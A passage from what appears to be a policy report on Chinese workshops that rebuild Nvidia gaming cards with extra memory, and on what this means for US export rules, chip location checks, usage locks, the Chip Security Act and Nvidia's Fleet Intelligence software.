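Reports also differ on drivers. The card in the Russian test worked with Nvidia's ordinary drivers, while Hardwareluxx says rebuilt RTX 4080s need adapted ones. Both could be true of different cards. A company that relied on adapted drivers would have to wait for someone to modify each update.

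Buyers of rebuilt cards normally lose the manufacturer's warranty. GPU Lab offers its own 90-day warranty, or a one-year warranty for an extra fee. A Chinese cloud company with hundreds of these cards could perhaps manage without a warranty by keeping spares, but a failure would be much more expensive for a laboratory with two cards.

### Which rebuilt cards really exist

Some of the rebuilt cards in the news are ordinary merchandise, and others may not exist.

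| Card | Claimed memory | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 and 4090D | 48 GB | Filmed rebuild, teardown, cloud rental | In volume sale |
| RTX 4080 and 4080 Super | 32 GB | Marketplace listings, cloud rental | In volume sale |
| RTX 5080 | 32 GB | A technician's claim | Plausible |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 48 GB | Press reports without a test | Plausible |
| RTX 5090 | 96 GB | Adverts and a photo of one side of a board | Unconfirmed |
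| RTX 5090 | 128 GB | One screenshot | Doubtful |

The first sign of volume use came in 2024, when Campbell reported in *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D and 32GB RTX 4080* that large Chinese cloud platforms were using many of both models. Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* traces the discovery to a single customer, who found both cards at his cloud provider. He could not see how many the provider had, but the cards presumably worked, since the provider was renting them out by the hour. In April 2025, Tech Critter reported that Chinese data centres were selling off surplus 48 GB RTX 4090Ds, which suggests that they had bought more than a few.

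There is weaker evidence that the RTX 5080 is being rebuilt with more memory. In December 2025 a Chinese repair technician said that 32 GB versions were already common, but Maruccia treats the claim as unconfirmed. The upgrade is technically plausible because the card, like the RTX 4080, has 16 GB on eight channels.

A 96 GB RTX 5090 is possible in theory, but the known offers are hard to trust. In September 2026 the Shenzhen manufacturer Suqiao listed one on Alibaba for $3,888 and described its memory as GDDR6X running at 14 gigabits per second. GDDR6X chips run faster than that and hold no more than 2 GB each. Tom's Hardware and Hardwareluxx's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* both conclude that such chips could provide at most 48 GB. That is the limit for an RTX 4090, but on the RTX 5090's 16 channels they would provide 64 GB, which is still less than the advertised 96 GB.

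The price also raises doubt. An ordinary RTX 5090 cost about $6,000 in the United States that month and about $4,500 in Shenzhen in early October, so Suqiao could have earned more by selling the donor card untouched.

A second offer appeared in November 2026 from a seller in Changsha who also advertised board designs and altered firmware. The seller would deal only with companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 получила 96 ГБ памяти* describes a photograph of one side of a board, which holds 16 memory chips of 3 GB each, or 48 GB. The photograph does not show the other side. VIK-on thinks the firmware may be the main obstacle to a working card.

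The evidence for the 128 GB version is a September 2025 post that listed a "prototype" at about $13,200 and included a screenshot of Nvidia's monitoring software. The screenshot is weak evidence that the card worked, since anyone can edit a screenshot and altered firmware might report memory that the card cannot use, but Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* took it as proof. Kundu, in *This custom Nvidia RTX 5090 mod packs a jaw-dropping 128GB of VRAM*, points out that the largest available chips held 3 GB, which limits a two-sided board to 96 GB. A 128 GB card would have needed 32 chips of 4 GB.

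Both articles also mention an RTX 4090 with 96 GB. Tom's Hardware says it used the best GDDR7 chips, but 24 of those chips at 3 GB each would total only 72 GB, so that account can't be right either.

### More memory, the same TPP

A workshop can double the RTX 4090D's memory to 48 GB without changing its total processing performance (TPP), because the TPP formula doesn't include memory. The card's score stays at 4,707, below the 4,800 threshold.

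A rebuilt RTX 4090D easily holds the 38.9 GB model, which is too large for the controlled RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory. The RTX 5090 is still much faster at anything that fits in its memory, so the rebuilt card is better only for larger models.

The RTX 4080's total processing performance (TPP) is only about 3,120, so a workshop in China can legally buy one, double its memory to 32 GB and resell it. If enough buyers are satisfied with these cards, stopping smugglers will do little to limit the supply of gaming cards for running AI models.

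### The 5090D V2 with 48 GB

Nvidia's latest gaming card for China, the RTX 5090D V2, may also have been rebuilt with more memory. In May 2026, *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA*, from Telepolis, reported that Chinese workshops were moving the card's die to new boards with altered firmware and up to 48 GB of memory. *Nvidia humilié*, from Tom's Hardware France, also mentions companies having the memory doubled for AI work. Neither article names a workshop or describes a test, and they may share a source.

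The 48 GB figure is at least consistent with the card's design. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia switched off four of the 16 memory channels, which left four empty places on the board. Two 2 GB chips on each of the other 12 channels make 48 GB. Switching the four channels back on could have given 64 GB and higher bandwidth, but no report claims that workshops have done this.

Telepolis suggests that Nvidia reduced the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB to make the card less attractive to AI companies. The reduction could also be a side effect of the bandwidth cut, because the chips on the four disabled channels were removed too. Nvidia could have kept the bandwidth at 1,344 GB/s and fitted 36 GB by using larger chips, but that would have cost more and competed with its own workstation cards.

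Workshops probably still have a supply of donor cards, despite China's reported import ban on the RTX 5090 D v2. Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, reports that Colorful launched a new version of the card in June, a few weeks after the ban supposedly began.

### Does any export rule count memory capacity?

None of the known US thresholds for these cards limits how much memory they can have. Those that deal with memory limit its bandwidth, and TechRadar's *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU* describes the April 2025 restrictions the same way. BIS also controls HBM, the memory in data-centre chips, but that rule measures bandwidth per unit of area, and gaming cards use a different type of memory.

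The RTX PRO 5500, the export-compliant workstation card that Chinese companies have ordered by the million, supports this reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, it has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory, more than two and a half times the 5090's. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* gives its bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, just below the 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel relayed to its Chinese customers in 2025. Nvidia presumably also limits the card's AI arithmetic, as it does in the RTX 5090D. So Nvidia seems to have designed the card around a bandwidth limit while treating capacity as unrestricted. This evidence is indirect, because BIS has not published its letters to Nvidia and could have set other conditions in them.

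BIS could reasonably add a limit on memory capacity, since memory determines which models a card can run. The limit would affect Nvidia much more than the workshops. BIS could stop a card built with 84 GB from being exported to China, but an RTX 4090D leaves the factory with 24 GB, and workshops that BIS cannot inspect add more later.

Controlling the memory chips would be difficult too. Graphics cards of every price use similar chips, and a workshop can take them from broken cards, as VIK-on did. In 2026 the worldwide memory shortage probably limited this trade more than any rule on chips could have, though it also raised the price of the professional cards that the rebuilt ones compete with.

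## What rebuilt cards mean for controls built into chips

BIS cannot inspect a workshop in Shenzhen, but a control built into a graphics card would arrive there with the card. Some researchers and lawmakers want AI chips to provide evidence of their location, or to stop working unless authorized. Rebuilt gaming cards are a good test of these proposals because workshops already take the cards apart, discard most of the original parts and reuse the rest.

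### Four kinds of control

A control can be placed on the card's label, in a memory chip on the board, in the firmware or in the die. The label carries a printed number. The memory chip stores the firmware and can also hold a serial number. A workshop can replace the firmware, although the die may run only versions the manufacturer has signed. The die can hold secret keys and fuses, which are microscopic links that the manufacturer burns out to record a number or permanently switch off a circuit.

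| Control | What it does | Where it can reside | After a workshop moves the die to a new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Distinguishes one chip from another | Label, board or die | Only an identity in the die remains |
| Location verification | Gives evidence of where a chip is | Key in the die, plus firmware or software | Works only if the new firmware still answers |
| Usage lock | Stops or slows a chip that lacks permission | Firmware or die | A lock in the die remains |
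| Performance limit | Caps speed, memory bandwidth or links | Board, firmware or die | A limit in the die remains |

A serial number on a label no longer identifies a card once someone removes the label. A secret key in the die is much harder to copy, because the chip never has to reveal it. In a process called attestation, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, reports that Nvidia already fuses keys for this purpose into the H100.

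A usage lock lets a chip work only with current permission. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Petrie, who also co-wrote the case for exempting gaming cards, designed another, in which thousands of small circuits across the die each count down an allowance and disable a piece of essential logic when it runs out. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would add only 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. A workshop could not unsolder the circuits because they are part of the die. Ansari rates such off-switches as still needing research, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype.

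Nvidia already sells cards with performance limits. It caps the AI arithmetic of the RTX 5090D and the memory bandwidth of its successor, though its specifications don't say whether fuses or firmware enforce the arithmetic cap. A separate proposal would limit a chip to 1 GB/s when exchanging data with chips outside an approved group. Two gaming cards training copies of a model with 1 billion parameters would then need about four seconds to exchange the 4 GB for each step, instead of 63 milliseconds. The limit would not affect one rebuilt card running a model by itself. Ansari also reports that start-ups already train models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, which makes such limits less useful.

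### How a delay becomes a distance

Location verification combines attestation with a timer:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each die and records the matching public key.
2. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts the timer.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, so that a different chip cannot answer instead.
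5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

greatest distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

Reply times can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km and cannot be in China. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Singapore on a slow connection.

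Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that far and back through optical fibre. This accuracy is enough to tell most countries apart, except near a border.

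Real networks add delays that vary from one moment to the next, so a server has to accept some slow replies from honest chips. This tolerance helps an operator who runs a chip in a forbidden place and relays its replies through an approved one. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how much distance it can hide:

hidden distance in km = 100 × (longest accepted round trip − shortest honest round trip)

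In their simulation of ordinary 5G, the two round trips differed by 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of about 3,900 km. A chip in Shenzhen could then pass for one in Singapore. Their system reduced the difference to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. The formula assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one, so an operator could usually hide less distance than this.

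Location verification would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates less than $1 million for set-up and maintenance over several years. Both cite the same study, by Brass and Aarne, so they probably counted different things. Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from China in the three months to October 2026.

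The bigger problem for small-scale trade is that the check works only when a chip is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. An RTX 5090 cannot reply from a suitcase or from a computer that its owner keeps offline. Home connections would also make the result less precise. If Wi-Fi and a broadband line add 15 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance grows by 1,500 km.

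### The argument from die transplants

The workshops' methods suggest an argument about where a control has to reside:

1. A control binds a rebuilt card only if it stays with the part that computes.
2. Workshops keep the die and replace the board.
3. They therefore discard controls on labels and boards, while keys and fuses in the die may survive.
4. The gaming cards already sold lack the necessary controls in their dies.

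If all this is right, chip-based controls can do little about the gaming cards now in circulation, and controls on future cards would have to be built into the die.

A control outside the die can have some effect if the card depends on something that only the manufacturer supplies. For example, Nvidia could write its drivers to reject any card whose memory does not match its original specification. Owners would then have to keep an old driver or find an altered one. Hardwareluxx says that rebuilt RTX 4080s already need adapted drivers, and people buy them anyway, so this would probably be more of a nuisance than a barrier. A label is also useful until the card reaches the workshop, because a customs officer can read it.

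Workshops keep the die, as the filmed conversions show, but they don't always replace the board. The Japanese shop that upgrades the RTX 2080 Ti solders larger memory chips onto the original board, and many diverted cards presumably stay as Nvidia's partners made them. But labels can fail without any soldering, as in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result with attestation from a powered-on chip.

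There is good evidence that information in the die survives a transplant. The workshop unsolders the die together with the small carrier that the factory mounted it on, without opening the silicon, and the rebuilt card still checks the die's identifying code against the firmware. Anything sealed into the same package would also move to the new board.

A key that survives does not necessarily let anyone control the card, though. It is used only when someone sends the card a challenge, and the new owner decides what firmware the card runs and how it connects to a network. The key might be more useful to an investigator who had bought a rebuilt card. If Nvidia had recorded which die went onto which board, the investigator could use the key to find the original serial number and perhaps the first buyer, which would partly make up for the loss of the label.

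Existing gaming cards seem to lack these controls. Nvidia's driver reports a unique identifier for every graphics processor, including gaming models, but altered software could report a different one. Nvidia does not advertise the H100's attestation for its gaming cards. By contrast, engineers have already built a basic version of the location check for the H100, a data-centre chip. A firmware update could add it to chips already sold, if their owners installed the update.

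Chips with built-in controls would take years to replace existing ones. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the controls and another four years for them to spread widely. If work started at the end of 2026, they would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The RTX 2080 Ti went on sale in 2018 and was still worth upgrading in 2026, so many of today's RTX 5090s could still be in use then.

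### The firmware that had to match

Even workshops that replace everything around the die are still constrained by the die itself. They seem to have got past the RTX 4090's firmware check only because material leaked from Nvidia, and nearly two years after the RTX 5090's launch, no 96 GB version has been confirmed. A check that Nvidia did not design to enforce export rules may therefore have delayed the workshops for a long time, though high prices for the card and its memory could also explain some of the delay.

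However, once a workshop had working firmware for the RTX 4090 from a single leak, it could copy it to every card of that model at almost no cost. Suppose, for illustration, that defeating a check costs $1 million. Spread over 100,000 cards, this adds $10 to each, which hardly matters to a seller with about $740 left for labour and profit. If every die needed a separate $1,000 attack, the same seller would lose money on each card.

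Designers can make attacks harder to repeat by giving each die its own key, so that someone who extracts one key learns nothing about the keys in other dies. This helps with identity and location checks, but not with a lock that opens for any licence carrying the manufacturer's signature, because all the dies check that signature in the same way. Petrie's design permanently wires the public key for checking licences into the die. If the matching private key leaked, the manufacturer could not replace the public key on chips it had already sold.

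Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces an inspector would find, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. This is a sensible standard for a treaty under which inspectors visit data centres. It would do much less against a workshop that no US inspector can enter, because the workshop's customers are unlikely to report a broken seal.

### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

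Nvidia has tried a usage lock on gaming cards before. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limit that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia said the check involved the driver, the firmware and the die.

The limit on that card lasted less than three weeks. In May 2021 Nvidia introduced a new version of the limit for several models. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within about three months, and all of it on most models after about a year.

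This precedent is discouraging for a lock on AI work, but not decisive. Nvidia was trying to recognise one type of calculation and leave everything else at full speed, which is harder than stopping a card altogether. It also had to keep ordinary customers happy. But a workshop that sells thousands of cards to AI companies has at least as much reason to defeat a lock as a miner had in 2021.

Some performance limits seem to have lasted longer. In the 16 months since Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D V2, no workshop is known to have reactivated the card's four disabled memory channels. If Nvidia disabled the channels with fuses, this would suggest that a permanent change to the die is harder to undo than a lock that has to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. But Nvidia has not published how it disabled them, and workshops may have had little reason to try.

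### The Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defined covered products by export classification. Read literally, that definition included the RTX 4090 and 5090.

The newer text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June, leaves out gaming cards by excluding graphics processors that their makers do not design or market for data centres. It also excludes every chip inside the United States. A workshop's server version might be covered, for the same reason it might lose the consumer exemption, but US officials could hardly make the workshop install a tracking mechanism.

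For the chips it does cover, the Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The department could accept periodic audits, statements from US-based companies that all their chips are accounted for, location checks using landmark servers, or another method that gives similar confidence. The Act does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (a lock that stops a chip from working outside an approved area), or hardware changes for location checks.

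The department would have a year after the Act became law to impose the first requirements. It would then have until the end of the second year to study stronger ones, and up to two more years to impose them. If the Act became law in December 2026, the stronger requirements might not take effect until the end of 2030.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these periods are too long. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case support the point about audits.

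The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the attached bills had changed very little, so the exclusion of gaming cards has probably survived.

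The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether tracking was possible, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had said privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it.

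### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software to help data-centre operators monitor the health of their chips, which could also show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers could choose not to use it.

Nvidia made the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it is free for customers with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre systems. The RTX 5090 is also a Blackwell card, but Nvidia does not offer the service for gaming cards.

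On 30 November Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, based outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery (*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia has not announced a start date or any penalty for customers who refuse.

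The requirement shows that Nvidia considers location checks practical for large customers. It is less clear how well they would work against a dishonest one, because the operator installs the software and can disable or remove it, as Rajaraman and colleagues note. If a neocloud's chips stopped reporting, Nvidia would at least know whom to ask. If a gamer's card stopped reporting, it would be harder to find out whether the card was in Shenzhen or its owner was on holiday.

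### Research proposals and gaming cards

In a November 2026 scheme, Rajaraman and colleagues try to take control of the check away from the operator by putting a 5G radio, a key and a lock in the same package as the die. The signal bypasses the computer's software and circuits, and the timing ends at the chip being checked. If the radio were elsewhere, an operator could lengthen the connection between it and the chip, and part of the measured distance would be meaningless.

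A workshop that moved the package to a new board would move the radio, key and lock with it, so the design would avoid the main weakness that die transplants expose. But each approved site would need a private 5G cell, run by a phone company or another independent operator. Rajaraman and colleagues intend the scheme for data centres and business sites, and explicitly exclude consumer cards in homes. They have tested the timing only in simulations, with one device per cell.

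| Proposal | Where the control resides | Does it cover gaming cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Audits, company statements, software or firmware | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Software that the operator runs | No |
| Location check in Avellar and Grunewald | Key in the die, firmware and landmark servers | No, it is for AI chips in data centres |
| 5G scheme of Rajaraman and colleagues | Radio, key and lock in the chip's package | No, it excludes consumer cards in homes |
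| Hardware survey by Ansari | All four places, depending on the mechanism | It mainly discusses data-centre chips |

Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, requiring engineering work but no fundamental research. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could be in use within about a year and rate their effectiveness as high. These judgements concern chips that stay in known buildings with permanent connections, so they are little evidence that the checks would work on a card that passes from one gamer to another.

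If the controls worked on data-centre chips, they could make gaming cards more attractive to smugglers. A buyer in China who feared that a diverted H200 would reveal its location might pay extra for a rebuilt RTX 4090 that could not do so. This could matter for running smaller models, though not much for training large ones, at which gaming cards are inefficient. The price of older gaming cards is therefore also relevant to judging the Act's effect.

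### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely. In 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 data-centre chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency also demanded documents and said it had information about the alleged backdoor. Nvidia denied that one existed.

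Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, then argued against building such features at all. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. His main argument is that if one authority can disable every chip, a hacker who gains its powers can disable them too, including Nvidia's processors in hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and data centres.

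He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have had access to the keys and could have used them to read private messages. Researchers soon found flaws in the design. The comparison is fair for a remote off-switch but weaker for a location check, because a key that only signs random numbers gives nobody access to an owner's data.

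Reber is therefore mostly objecting to usage locks, which the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require. He also distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that customers install knowingly. Fleet Intelligence started as that kind of software, but it is harder to call optional now that Nvidia plans to require foreign neoclouds to run it, though they will know they are running it.

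Supporters of a lock can reply that its design need not be secret. Ansari describes a proposal to base the secure processor on published designs so that outsiders can look for flaws. But publishing a design does not guarantee that it is secure. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's processors, which Intel designed to keep intruders out. Some proposals would also require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

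None of this is likely to reassure the Chinese regulator. An American company's promise not to use a lock against Chinese customers would offer them little protection if US law could force the company to use it. Even a simple location check gives Beijing another reason to favour domestic chips, and gives Chinese buyers of smuggled hardware a reason to prefer cards made before such checks existed.

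### Privacy and offline use

A location check on gaming cards would cover millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A result accurate to 20 miles reveals no more than a website can usually guess from an internet address. But unlike an internet address, which can change, a key in the die stays the same for the life of the card, so whoever ran the landmark servers could record where each card had been, across several owners.

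To limit the intrusion, the server could record only whether a card was in a permitted country and delete the measurements. Nvidia publishes the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' machines, and says the program collects only technical data and cannot change the machine's settings. Gamers could check similar software by reading its source code, though they would still have to trust whoever runs the servers that receive the data.

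Offline use is harder to accommodate. If a card kept working without contacting a server, a Chinese company could defeat the check by disconnecting the card from the internet. But if the card stopped working, a gamer with a broken router couldn't use a card worth thousands of dollars.

The 5G scheme tries to ease this choice with leases. Each successful check lets the chip work for a set period, and a chip whose lease has expired starts working again after the next successful check. About one honest check in 1,000 fails by design. If a million gaming cards were each checked every hour, and one failure stopped a card, there would be nearly 9 million interruptions a year. A lease long enough to cover one missed check would reduce that to about 9,000 if failures were independent, but the number would be higher because a home connection that fails is often still down an hour later.

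A 30-day lease would solve most of these problems for gamers, but a diverted card would then work for up to 30 days after its last successful check. A trader could also send the card abroad and have it checked again through a relay to gain another month. Large data centres can manage with much shorter leases because they have permanent connections and technicians on site.
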